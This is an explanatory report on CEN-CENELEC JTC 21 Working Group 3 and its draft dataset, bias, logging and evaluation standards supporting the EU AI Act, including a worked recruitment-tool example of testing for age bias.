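# CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Working Group 3: engineering standards for the EU AI Act

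## What is Working Group 3, and what legal force will its standards have?

Working Group 3 (WG 3), "Engineering aspects", is one of five working groups in JTC 21, the joint technical committee on artificial intelligence of CEN and CENELEC. EU law recognises these two standards organisations and one other, ETSI. WG 3 writes technical standards to support the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, published in July 2024. Its two main drafts cover dataset quality (prEN 18284) and bias (prEN 18283), where "prEN" marks a draft European standard (EN). The group also works on ways to measure how well AI systems handle language and images, and is responsible for the European version of an international standard on logging, the automatic recording of events in an AI system.

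The drafts are for providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A system is high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure, or if it is used in certain regulated products. High-risk systems carry the strictest duties of any systems allowed on the market.

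### Why the AI Act leaves the detail to standards

The Act states those duties in general terms. For example, Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors, all in view of the system's intended purpose. It does not define a measure of representativeness or an acceptable error rate. A single figure could hardly suit both a system that ranks job applicants and one that helps run a power grid.

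EU product law has worked this way since 1985, when the "New Approach" limited legislation to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards. The European Commission described this history in February 2026, in its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry into the AI standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. *European AI standardization and the AI Act* (Hilding and Fischer, 2024), which gives the perspective of Danish Standards, the Danish national standards body, describes how the legislator makes the political decisions and sets mandatory goals, and the technical standards follow from them.

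James Davenport of the University of Bath, the convenor (chair) of WG 3, gives a more practical reason. In StandICT.eu's *James Davenport*, a profile largely in his own words, he calls the Act's articles "quite daunting" to comply with directly, and argues that the people who write standards, of whom he is one, are practitioners "who know what is meaningful in practice". The scheme also does not fully separate goals from technique, because whoever decides how to measure "sufficiently representative" decides part of what the law requires.

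### JTC 21 and the Commission's two requests

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, three years before the AI Act became law. They say they acted on recommendations in their response to the Commission's White Paper on AI, a CEN-CENELEC focus group's roadmap, and Germany's standardisation roadmap for AI. Danish Standards runs the secretariat. Sebastian Hallensleben chaired the committee in 2024 and, as CEN-CENELEC's *News* (2026) shows, still did in the summer of 2026. The committee writes European standards and adopts international ones, especially those of SC 42, the AI committee of ISO and IEC. Adoption means taking over an ISO/IEC text as a European document, usually without changes.

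The Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, in decision C(2023)3215, when the Act was still a proposal. In 2025 it repealed that decision and replaced it with C(2025)3871, which fits the final text of the Act and covers the requirements for high-risk systems. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an entry in a commercial catalogue, lists the requests as M/593 and M/613. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides shown to national delegates, gives the deadlines as April 2025 for the first request and August 2026 for the second, and WG 3's main drafts missed both.

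### From request to citation

A harmonised standard normally passes through these stages:

1. The Commission issues a standardisation request, a decision that tells CEN and CENELEC which standards to write, for which legal requirements and by when. The AI request also obliges them to report on progress every six months.

2. A working group writes the draft. National standards bodies nominate the experts, who are supposed to reach consensus. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers without votes. They advise on the law but do not draft, and the rules of CEN and CENELEC keep working documents inside the organisations.

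3. The Commission reviews the draft before it goes out to the public. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to publish, reports this check for several JTC 21 drafts. WG 3 aimed to hand over its dataset and bias drafts by 15 June 2026.

4. In the public enquiry, national standards bodies collect comments on the draft and vote on it. They have 12 weeks, according to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone with an interest can comment through a national body, and JTC 21's 17 partner and liaison organisations can send comments too. To pass, a draft needs both enough national members in favour and enough votes when weighted by population.

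5. The project editor proposes an answer to every comment. Experts who disagree can ask for reconsideration, and the working group settles those requests in meetings.

6. The national bodies vote once more, on the final text. This is the formal vote.

7. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.

8. The Commission assesses the finished standard against the Act and the request. For the AI standards it has chosen to rely on its own staff in the AI Office, with help from its Joint Research Centre, instead of outside consultants.

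9. If the assessment is favourable, the Commission adopts a decision to publish the standard's reference in the Official Journal of the EU. This is citation.

A draft can fail its enquiry. This happened to EN 18286, the first text to reach publication, which is a quality management standard from WG 2, a sister group of WG 3. The enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. The draft failed on both national votes and weighted population. WG 2 scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to deal with requests for reconsideration, and the standard was published in July.

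A standard must also pass the Commission's assessment, which it can fail even if every national body supports the text. The Commission uses a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Its criteria include wording clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests that others can reproduce. A standard should not interpret the law or repeat it unsuitably. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company. These criteria are difficult for WG 3 because much of good data work is judgement about a system's purpose. The Commission applied the checklist to all the AI drafts in February 2025, partly to give the experts early warning.

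### What citation changes

Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that a system that meets the cited standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. If the Commission cited a finished EN 18284 for the dataset requirements of Article 10, for example, a provider that followed the standard would no longer have to build its own case that its data are good enough. An authority that disagreed would start from the assumption that the provider had complied.

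The presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. Following a logging standard, for example, gives a provider no presumption that it meets its duties on bias. Davenport notes that a harmonised standard records its coverage in Annex ZA, which links the standard's clauses to articles of the law.

A standard gives no presumption of conformity until it is cited. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had cited no standard for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that standard's July publication, calling it the "first harmonized European standard", but did not report a citation. "Harmonized" here describes the standard's purpose and does not mean that it has been cited. WG 3's work is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's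 standards authorities, still listed the group's dataset, bias and computer vision texts as under development. Those drafts could not yet help a provider legally, though engineers might find them useful.

Using a harmonised standard is voluntary, even after citation. A provider can show by other means that its system complies with the Act. In practice there is a strong incentive to use the standard, especially for a small company that would otherwise have to work out what Article 10 requires and then persuade an authority that its system complies.

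The EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission accepts both rulings but says they apply to a standard only once it has been cited. In its view, a draft has no legal effects, so the public has no comparable claim to see it. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the inquiry, wants the drafting itself to be open.

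A member state or the European Parliament can also lodge a formal objection if it thinks a cited standard does not meet the law's requirements. The Commission then keeps, restricts or withdraws the reference. If standards are missing or inadequate, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt technical rules called common specifications. In February 2026 it had no plan to do so, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment. It was considering guidance to fill the gap in the meantime.

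### WG 3 and its sister groups

JTC 21 divides the work as follows:

- WG 1 is the strategic advisory group. It hosts the task group on inclusiveness and is preparing a technical report, a purely informative document, on how the AI Act standards fit together.
- WG 2, "Operational aspects", handles risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the rules.
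- WG 3, "Engineering aspects", handles data, bias, the evaluation of language and vision systems, and the adoption of several international texts.
- WG 4, "Foundational and societal aspects", handles the trustworthiness framework and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists.
- WG 5 handles cybersecurity.

WG 3's formal mandate is to deal with "technical aspects of engineering for AI", according to *CEN/CLC/JTC 21/WG 3 Engineering aspects*, a page from the German standards institute DIN. That single line could cover almost anything in JTC 21, so the list of work items is a better guide to what the group does.

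Hilding and Fischer's May 2024 slides list two convenors, Davenport and Anders Kofod-Petersen of Denmark. Davenport still signed as convenor in June 2025, in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), and his undated StandICT.eu profile also lists him as convenor. The slides are the only evidence that Kofod-Petersen held the post, and it is unclear whether he still does.

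The table below lists the group's work items. German project records, such as DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for the bias draft, name WG 3 as the responsible European committee for all four European texts. ETUC's newsletters list the international texts under WG 3 as well. Davenport's slides link the dataset and bias drafts to Article 10, and ETUC links the logging text to Article 12. The other entries in the article column are inferred from each text's subject.

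| Number | Subject | AI Act article | Origin | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | European | In development in July 2026; DIN lists no draft for enquiry |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | 10 | European | In development in July 2026; DIN lists a draft edition dated November 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating computer vision systems | 15 (accuracy) | European | Submitted to enquiry on 19 March 2026, according to iTeh Standards |
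| prEN 18288 | Taxonomy of computer vision tasks | 15, indirectly | European | Submitted to enquiry in April 2026; DIN took comments until 15 July |
| prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluating language processing systems | 15 (accuracy) | ISO/IEC, joint work | Approved with comments by February 2026; international text still in development in July |
| prEN ISO/IEC TR 23281 | Overview of language processing tasks | 15, indirectly | ISO/IEC, joint work | Approved with comments by February 2026 |
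| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | AI system logging | 12 (record-keeping) | ISO/IEC, parallel work | Enquiry until 10 February 2026; international text still in development in July |
| EN ISO/IEC 5259 series | Data quality for analytics and machine learning | 10, by subject | ISO/IEC, adopted | Part 1 finished in 2025 |

The November date for the bias draft is a catalogue edition date, which does not show that the enquiry has opened. The 5259 series is further along than the rest because it directly adopts texts that ISO and IEC had already finished. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-1* (2025) shows an enquiry on the first part from January to April 2025, and an Albanian record, DPS's *prSSH EN ISO/IEC 5259-1:2025* (2026), refers to the European edition that followed. Beyond the projects in the table, Davenport's own list of his work as convenor includes joint work with ISO and IEC on the robustness of neural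 networks (ISO/IEC 24029) and overseeing the European side of the revision of ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring the performance of machine learning systems.

The table omits one large project, the trustworthiness framework (prEN 18229), because it belongs to WG 4. It is easy to mistake for a WG 3 project because in early 2026 the series covered logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, which overlapped with WG 3's logging and evaluation texts. The numbering adds to the confusion because SC 42 also has a Working Group 3, called "Trustworthiness", according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2025).

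WG 3 and WG 4 overlap most on logging, where both have drafts on the same duty. WG 4 has prEN 18229-1, a European draft that had narrowed to logging alone by May 2026, when it went to enquiry (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*). WG 3 is responsible for adopting ISO/IEC 24970, which ETUC expects to support Article 12 "at least in part" if the Commission assesses it favourably. On accuracy, WG 3 covers less than WG 4 did, with methods for evaluating language and vision systems but no general framework. Davenport lists the interface between the two groups among his duties.

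## What do the draft standards on datasets and bias require?

Both of WG 3's main drafts support Article 10 of the AI Act, which governs the data that providers use to build and test high-risk systems. The fullest free outline of the drafts, a set of slides that Davenport prepared in June 2025, gives their clause headings but not the requirements under them. Outsiders can therefore see which subjects the drafts cover, but mostly not what a provider must do to comply.

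### What Article 10 demands

The article covers three kinds of data. A model learns from training data, developers tune it with validation data, and they measure the finished system with testing data. Paragraph 2 requires data governance and management practices that suit the system's intended purpose. These practices must deal with eight matters:

- the design choices;
- how the provider collected the data and where they came from, including the original purpose of collecting any personal data;
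- preparation, such as labelling, cleaning and combining data;
- assumptions about what the data measure and represent;
- whether enough suitable data are available;
- possible biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination;
- measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases;
- gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and ways to close them.

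On bias, the Act singles out systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. A recruitment tool's outputs can do this if its provider retrains it on records of the people it helped to hire, because those records leave out the applicants it wrongly rejected.

Paragraph 3 contains the requirements on relevance, representativeness, completeness and errors quoted earlier. It also requires the data to have suitable statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the system will be used. A provider may combine several datasets to achieve this. Recital 67, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) quotes in its guidance on hiring tools, applies the same requirements to labels. Under paragraph 4, the data must reflect the place and setting of use where the intended purpose requires it. For example, job applications from one country may not represent applicants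 in another country with different school qualifications.

Paragraph 5 allowed providers to use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this provision to a new Article 4a. Under paragraph 6, only the testing data must meet the requirements if a high-risk system involves no training. The Omnibus also postponed all these duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

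### The dataset draft, prEN 18284

The scope of prEN 18284, which StandICT.eu's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI* reproduces, promises both guidance and requirements for creating and managing datasets, for use with any AI technology. It also promises metrics and a method for assessing data quality. The June 2025 version followed a dataset from planning to retirement:

| Clause | Subject | Points named on Davenport's slides |
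|---|---|---|
| 6 | Dataset governance | Prior planning; connection with the provider's quality management system |
| 7 | Raw data | Poisoned data; removing bias from data |
| 8 | Annotations | Poisoned annotations; removing bias from annotations |
| 9 | Release | Terminology from ISO 12792, on transparency |
| 10 | Maintenance | Retiring a dataset |
| 11 | Use in AI | Independence of testing data |

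Annotations are labels that people or software add to raw data. In a recruitment dataset, the raw data might be job applications and the annotations a recruiter's marks of "suitable" or "unsuitable". Treating raw data and annotations separately makes sense because an accurate application can have an unfair label. Data are poisoned when someone has tampered with them to change how the system behaves.

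The draft refers to the cybersecurity standard for poisoning and to prEN 18283 for removing bias. Davenport adds that WG 3 cannot easily rely on the work of JTC 13, the CEN-CENELEC cybersecurity committee, because the AI Act also applies to systems that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does not cover.

Clause 11 calls for "semantic independence of testing data". The slides do not explain the phrase, but it probably means more than ensuring that no record appears in both the training and the testing data. For example, someone might apply for two jobs with slightly different versions of the same CV. Removing exact duplicates would leave both versions in the data. If one is then used for training and the other for testing, the tool's score will be too high, because it has already been trained on almost the same example.

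The scope names four quality characteristics but does not define them. In ordinary usage, applied to a recruitment tool, they mean roughly the following:

- **Representativeness:** the data resemble the people and situations the system will meet. If 12% of future applicants are over 60, about 12% of the data should come from such applicants.
- **Relevance:** the data bear on the system's purpose. Applications for engineering jobs may reveal little about who would make a good nurse.
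- **Completeness:** the data contain the records and values that the purpose requires. Missing employment dates would be a problem for a tool that assesses experience.
- **Correctness:** the values and labels are accurate. A qualified applicant should not carry the label "unqualified".

The draft's definitions may be narrower. They matter because a completeness metric could count empty fields, missing groups of people, or both.

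### The bias draft, prEN 18283

The bias draft covers bias that comes from the design of the algorithm as well as from data, according to StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*. For example, a model trained only to maximise overall accuracy may work poorly for a small group, because errors for that group barely affect the total.

The June 2025 version began by describing how bias appears in AI systems and datasets (clause 6) and giving examples (clause 7). An international report, ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021), had already catalogued sources of bias such as developers' stereotypes and flaws in data. Clause 8 contained the management requirements, which connect with the provider's risk and quality management. Clause 9 covered assessment, including a process for examining datasets and a subclause on measures of bias.

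Of the last two clauses, one covered reducing bias and the other covered reducing its impact. The slides name no techniques, but common ones illustrate the difference. A provider can reduce bias in the data by collecting more applications from older people or by having several recruiters relabel doubtful cases. If bias remains, the provider can reduce its impact by adjusting the model's decision threshold or sending affected cases to a human reviewer. Both clauses had subheadings for raw data and annotations. The slides show none for bias from design choices, although the scope includes it.

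The draft's scope leaves open whether companies can decide for themselves which biases count. In the context of the AI Act, it "includes bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system, such as an employer with a recruitment tool. On a narrow reading, the scope would cover only the biases that these companies specify as unwanted. The word "includes" and the reference to the Act allow a wider reading, and in any case a company's specification cannot remove its legal duty to look for biases that may lead to unlawful discrimination.

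### What changed in 2026

Work on both drafts continued after June 2025, almost all of it out of public view. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) drew on the January 2026 working documents but described the two drafts only by their publicly known scope, because the content was confidential and could still change. In March, WG 3's parent committee circulated another working draft on bias. The European trade unions used the five-week consultation to propose more guidance on mitigating bias, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*.

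DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) lists the November 2026 edition of the bias draft with the same scope as on StandICT.eu's page, but without a table of contents. DIN's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI* shows only the scope of the dataset draft. The public record therefore does not show which clauses WG 3 added, dropped or rewrote.

The law behind the drafts has changed. A standard covering the conditions for using sensitive data would now have to refer to Article 4a, and providers should keep this in mind when reading the June 2025 slides.

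### The earlier report, TR 18115

JTC 21 had already published one document on the subject, the technical report *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (CEN-CENELEC, TR 18115, November 2024). It gives an overview of standards and EU laws on data and is meant to promote a common vocabulary.

The report compares quality characteristics from several ISO and IEC standards, including the 5259 series on data quality, and relates some of them to the AI Act. It also describes the data life cycle and the properties a dataset needs for unbiased testing. Its examples come from the Italian and Spanish public sectors and from healthcare. Someone drafting a standard could use it as a guide to existing material, and one of its figures is meant to help identify new requirements for harmonisation.

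TR 18115 gives no presumption of conformity because it is purely informative. It has no normative references (other documents that users must apply to follow it) and leaves users to choose standards that suit their context. It sets no requirements against which an authority could check a recruitment dataset. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, stress that neither TR 18115 nor ISO/IEC TS 12791, a technical specification on treating unwanted bias, is a standard. In their view, both documents avoid the hard questions of what bias is and how to mitigate it properly.

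### An illustration: testing a recruitment tool

Nannini and colleagues call bias management critical for recruitment tools.

A provider tests its tool on 10,000 applicants, of whom 300 are over 60. That is 3% of the test data, but people over 60 make up 12% of the target population. A test set with the same proportions as the population would contain 1,200 of them.

Suppose the tool makes the wrong decision for 10% of applicants in both age groups. If the applicants are a random sample of their group, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the error rate and n is the number of people. The results are:

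- For the 300 applicants over 60, the margin is about 3.4 percentage points, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6.6% to 13.4%.
- For the other 9,700, the margin is about 0.6 points, which gives a range from 9.4% to 10.6%.

The provider knows much less about how the tool treats older applicants. The two measured rates are equal, but the true rate for older applicants could still be a few points higher. With 1,200 older applicants, the margin of error would fall to 1.7 points, and with about 3,500 it would fall to one point.

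Underrepresentation can also distort the overall result. If the true error rate were 20% for people over 60 and 10% for everyone else, the expected error rate would be 10.3% in this test but 11.2% in the target population. The provider can correct the average by giving each older applicant more weight. However, weighting adds no information about older applicants, so the margin of error for that group stays at about 4.5 points for a 20% error rate.

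The margin of error also depends on which type of mistake the provider measures. An employer may care most about how often the tool rejects qualified people. If only 100 of the 300 older applicants are qualified, the provider has 100 cases from which to estimate that rate, and if the rate is 10%, the margin grows to 5.9 percentage points.

Judging by the outline and scopes, the drafts settle much of the procedure. The provider has to plan the dataset, assess its representativeness with defined metrics, keep the testing data independent, examine the data for bias and act on what it finds. None of the public material gives a minimum number of older applicants or a maximum gap between 3% and 12%. Unless the full texts contain such figures, the provider must decide:

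- whether the target population is everyone who applies, everyone who is qualified or the whole workforce;
- which groups to examine, and whether to draw the line at 60 or 50;
- which errors to count, and against whose judgement of a "suitable" applicant;
- how much uncertainty, and how large a difference between groups, to accept.

Some of this flexibility is sensible, because a tool for hiring apprentices and a tool for hiring judges have different applicants, and a fixed share of people over 60 in the data would be wrong for at least one of them. But two providers could follow the same procedure with the same data and reach opposite conclusions. As *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) notes, standards do not replace the legal requirements, which organisations remain fully responsible for meeting.

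### Using sensitive data to detect bias

Checking results by age is legally simpler than checking them by ethnicity, religion or disability. EU data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health. A provider that wants to know whether its tool rejects disabled applicants more often may need data it would normally be forbidden to use.

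The old Article 10(5) allowed providers to do this under conditions that Article 4a(1) keeps. A provider may use the data only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not serve the purpose effectively. The provider must limit re-use, protect the data with state-of-the-art measures such as pseudonymisation, control and document access, and keep the data from other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must also record why it needed the data.

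In June 2025 WG 3 was not standardising this provision. Davenport said this was because the provision is a conditional permission, not a requirement, and because the committee had little earlier work to build on and too little specific knowledge. He asked how anyone could standardise "strictly necessary" and "cannot be effectively fulfilled", and said that help would be welcome.

*UGAF-ITS* (2026) confirms the lack of earlier work. It matched the AI Act's provisions with those of ISO and the US standards institute NIST, and found no counterpart to this permission in either. The first reason is weaker, because anyone who uses the permission must meet all its conditions. Several of these, such as pseudonymisation, access control and deletion, are familiar engineering tasks that a standard could describe. Necessity is much harder to describe because it depends on what a provider could have learned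 from other data, which can change as methods for producing synthetic data improve.

The Omnibus made the gap more important by extending the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The stated reason for the extension is that harmful bias can also come from the way an organisation uses a system, and from systems outside the high-risk category, such as tools that score applications for public permits. The Omnibus does not oblige these additional providers and deployers to look for bias.

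Civil society groups objected to the change. The digital rights network EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) lists special category data among the areas where the law weakens or complicates safeguards. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) also treats the change as problematic. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities had raised the use of such data for bias detection as a key concern about the original proposal, as the legal news site Mondaq reported. The EU responds in the regulation's recitals that the new users must meet the same limits, conditions and safeguards as before. The words that Davenport found hard to standardise therefore matter even more, because many more organisations now have to interpret them.

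### Can a technical standard define unlawful bias?

WG 3 also needed help with the measures themselves. Davenport marked the subclause on measures of bias "help welcomed" and asked for more input on dataset governance and the data life cycle. Many measures exist, but choosing between those that conflict is difficult. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) describes one set, ETSI's 18 metrics for data quality in AI, and reports that tests on real datasets found privacy risks and gender bias.

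In the recruitment example, suppose 40% of older applicants and 50% of younger ones are qualified. A tool that made no mistakes would pass 40% of the first group and 50% of the second, so it would look fair if judged by error rates but not if judged by pass rates. To make the pass rates equal, the tool would have to reject some qualified younger people or pass some unqualified older ones. A standard can explain both measures, but engineers cannot decide which one matters on technical grounds alone.

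The law does not settle the choice either. *It's complicated* (2025), a study of the Act's non-discrimination provisions, notes that "fairness" is not a specific legal term and that the closest equivalent is "non-discrimination". Under EU employment law, a neutral rule that puts older applicants at a particular disadvantage can be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. A difference in pass rates may be evidence of discrimination, but a court would also ask why the employer used the rule and whether a less harmful one was available.

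Davis and Schmidt doubt that standards can handle bias well, because it depends so heavily on context that useful advice for all high-risk systems might require a very large number of documents. A short standard could be too vague to help, and a detailed one could be too rigid for the variety of systems and social values. They also question whether standards bodies, whose expertise is mainly technical, can legitimately decide such matters. Experts who decide alone may exceed their role, but if they wait for groups with opposing interests to agree, they may never reach a decision.

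There are reasonable replies, some from Davis and Schmidt themselves. European bodies have an easier task than ISO in one respect, because they are guided by EU fundamental rights and do not need worldwide agreement. In its January 2025 draft of the revised request, the Commission told CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection. Davis and Schmidt also concede that criticising the decision to rely on standards is easier than finding an alternative within the EU's system.

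*Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that criteria based on fairness metrics can help evaluate the risk of discrimination. This is compatible with the sceptics' main point if the metrics are treated as evidence that isn't conclusive. WG 3 could require the recruitment provider to report error rates and pass rates by age group, with margins of error, and to justify any large difference. An authority or court could then examine this evidence without presuming that a tool below some fixed threshold is lawful.

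## How much comes from ISO/IEC texts, and are the drafts specific enough?

Roughly three quarters of WG 3's projects build on an ISO/IEC text, but its two main drafts, on datasets and bias, are European. This rough count comes from the dashboard JTC 21 published through ETUC's newsletter in September 2024, and it includes early-stage proposals. JTC 21's policy was to use international work "wherever possible", to save time and limit divergence. It wrote its own texts largely to fill gaps between the ISO/IEC documents and the AI Act.

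### Three routes into the programme

| Route | Who writes the text | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Identical adoption | ISO and IEC finish it, then CEN and CENELEC take it over unchanged | ISO/IEC 5259 parts 1 to 4 (data quality); TR 24027 (bias); TR 24029-1 (robustness of neural networks) |
| Parallel development | SC 42 leads, and the text goes through the ISO/IEC and European procedures together | ISO/IEC 24970 (logging); 23282 (evaluating language systems); TS 12791 (treating unwanted bias) |
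| European drafting | JTC 21 | prEN 18284 (datasets); prEN 18283 (bias); prEN 18281 (evaluating computer vision) |

The 5259 series shows how quickly Europe can adopt ISO/IEC standards. ISO and IEC published the parts in 2024, and a year later the catalogue of Estonia's standards body, EVS (2025), offered European editions of all four. They cover terminology, quality measures, management requirements and a process framework. The process framework gives common approaches for organisations of any type or size, including for labelling training data, and its scope excludes specific tools. The series is useful background to Article 10, but it is much too general to provide a test that a particular dataset could fail.

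Parallel development follows the Vienna Agreement, under which ISO and CEN have avoided duplicating each other's work since 1991. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the usual result as two layers, in which ISO provides the technical specification and CEN connects it to EU law. Smith is the project editor of the logging standard, so this is an insider's account of how the system should work.

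Text developed jointly with ISO has to suit countries outside the EU. WG 4's project on AI-enhanced nudging, for example, needed a new proposal without the European references before joint development could go ahead. In 2024 JTC 21 declined joint development of two standards that matter more for the Act, on risk management and on trustworthiness, citing "the specificities of the European context". ETUC reported in February 2026 that the resulting risk management draft covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Timing can also rule out cooperation. When SC 42 suggested developing TR 18115, WG 3's report on data governance, in parallel, the European work was already too advanced.

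### Why an adopted standard is not a harmonised one

ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, is the clearest example. ISO/IEC published it in 2023, and CEN approved it as a European standard in March 2026 "without any modification". National standards bodies then had until September to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. These steps do not give a provider a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

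The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could support Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. It decided against this because of "foundational differences" between the two texts in their concepts of risk and the purposes of their management systems. The Commission did not elaborate in its reply to the Ombudsman, but the texts suggest what it meant. 42001 is meant to help an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives", and its planning clause deals with risks and opportunities together. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

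If a recruitment tool wrongly rejects older applicants, a company focused on its own objectives might worry about lawsuits and lost talent. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts even if the company never suffers for it. The contrast is only partial, because ISO/IEC 42001 also calls for an assessment of an AI system's impacts. Still, JTC 21 wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for Article 17.

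An ISO/IEC text can also gain legal effect indirectly, if a harmonised standard makes it a normative reference. Smith's *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* says the referenced text then becomes part of the route to a presumption of conformity, but only through the harmonised standard that refers to it. This may happen with logging.

### Logging: two texts for one article

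Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and must support the provider's monitoring after sale and the deployer's monitoring during use. The article also sets minimum contents for the records of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a watch list.

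ISO/IEC 24970 describes logging for AI systems in general. In the draft that national bodies voted on from November 2025 to February 2026, a log entry can contain a timestamp, its source, a code for the type of event, the data and a severity rating. For a recruitment tool, one entry might record that the ranking component gave application 4,127 a score of 0.31 at 09:14, and another that a recruiter overrode the result at 09:20.

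The draft groups the triggers for logging under three headings:

- **Operation:** for example software errors, unusual inputs, and users' requests and their outcomes.
- **Automated monitoring:** for example signs of an attack, unwanted bias, or drift, where a model's performance changes over time.
- **Human oversight:** for example a person's intervention or an audit.

Further clauses cover which information to log, as well as log storage and access. An annex gives an example of an information model, a common structure for log data. The annex is informative, so a provider can follow the standard and still organise its logs differently.

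Risk determines which events a provider must detect, treat as relevant and log. According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. Logging also costs money and can slow the system down, so recording everything is not always sensible.

WG 4's logging draft, prEN 18229-1, is much closer to the wording of Article 12. The comparison below uses the contents list in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and the public part of the ISO/IEC draft:

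| Article 12 | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability suited to the system's purpose | Requires links between events where risk, purpose and feasibility justify them | Defines levels of traceability |
| Situations that may present a risk | General requirement | Two subclauses on hazardous situations |
| Substantial modifications | No separate heading | Own subclause |
| Monitoring after sale | General requirement to support monitoring until retirement | Own subclause |
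| Monitoring by the deployer | Clause on users' access to logs | Own subclause |
| Remote biometric identification | No separate heading | Subclauses on period of use, reference database, input data and the people who review results |

The European draft also requires providers to keep reassessing which events to log. According to DIN's contents list, the draft includes a summary table of events to log, which could give engineers a more concrete starting point than the ISO/IEC text's general principles.

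prEN 18229-1 makes ISO/IEC 24970 a normative reference. If the Commission cites the European standard, a provider that relies on it will also have to apply the relevant parts of the international one. WG 3's text would then matter legally even if the Commission never cited it separately.

The link also changes how a provider identifies risks. ISO/IEC 24970 gives two examples of risk management standards, one international (ISO/IEC 23894) and one European (prEN 18228). The European logging draft makes only prEN 18228 a normative reference. This makes it harder for a provider to choose what to log based on risks to its own business. Choosing that way would repeat the problem the Commission found in 42001. But a provider may need four documents to comply with one article, because prEN 18229-1 also refers to the quality management standard. The risk management standard was still in development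 in July 2026, and ISO/IEC 24970 had only reached its final draft by June.

### Accuracy and robustness

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If a system keeps learning after sale, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. The article sets no minimum score for any of these requirements.

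WG 3's work on accuracy is mostly about measurement. According to ETUC, ISO/IEC 23282 defines methods for evaluating language systems, gives guidance on choosing and interpreting them, and sets requirements for implementing metrics and for the technical resources used in the evaluation. The accompanying TR 23281 lists language tasks and the competing names for them, and covers all languages and dialects. Dialect coverage matters because a system can be accurate in standard German and much less accurate in a Swiss dialect. For images, WG 3 has two corresponding European drafts, prEN 18281 on evaluation and prEN 18288 on the names of tasks.

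The language standard fits a recruitment tool's extraction of job titles from CVs, but it may not cover the tool's final ranking of applicants. The revision of ISO/IEC 4213, which covers classification, regression, clustering and recommendation, looks more relevant to the ranking. In 2024 JTC 21 planned to refer to ISO/IEC 4213 instead of adopting it.

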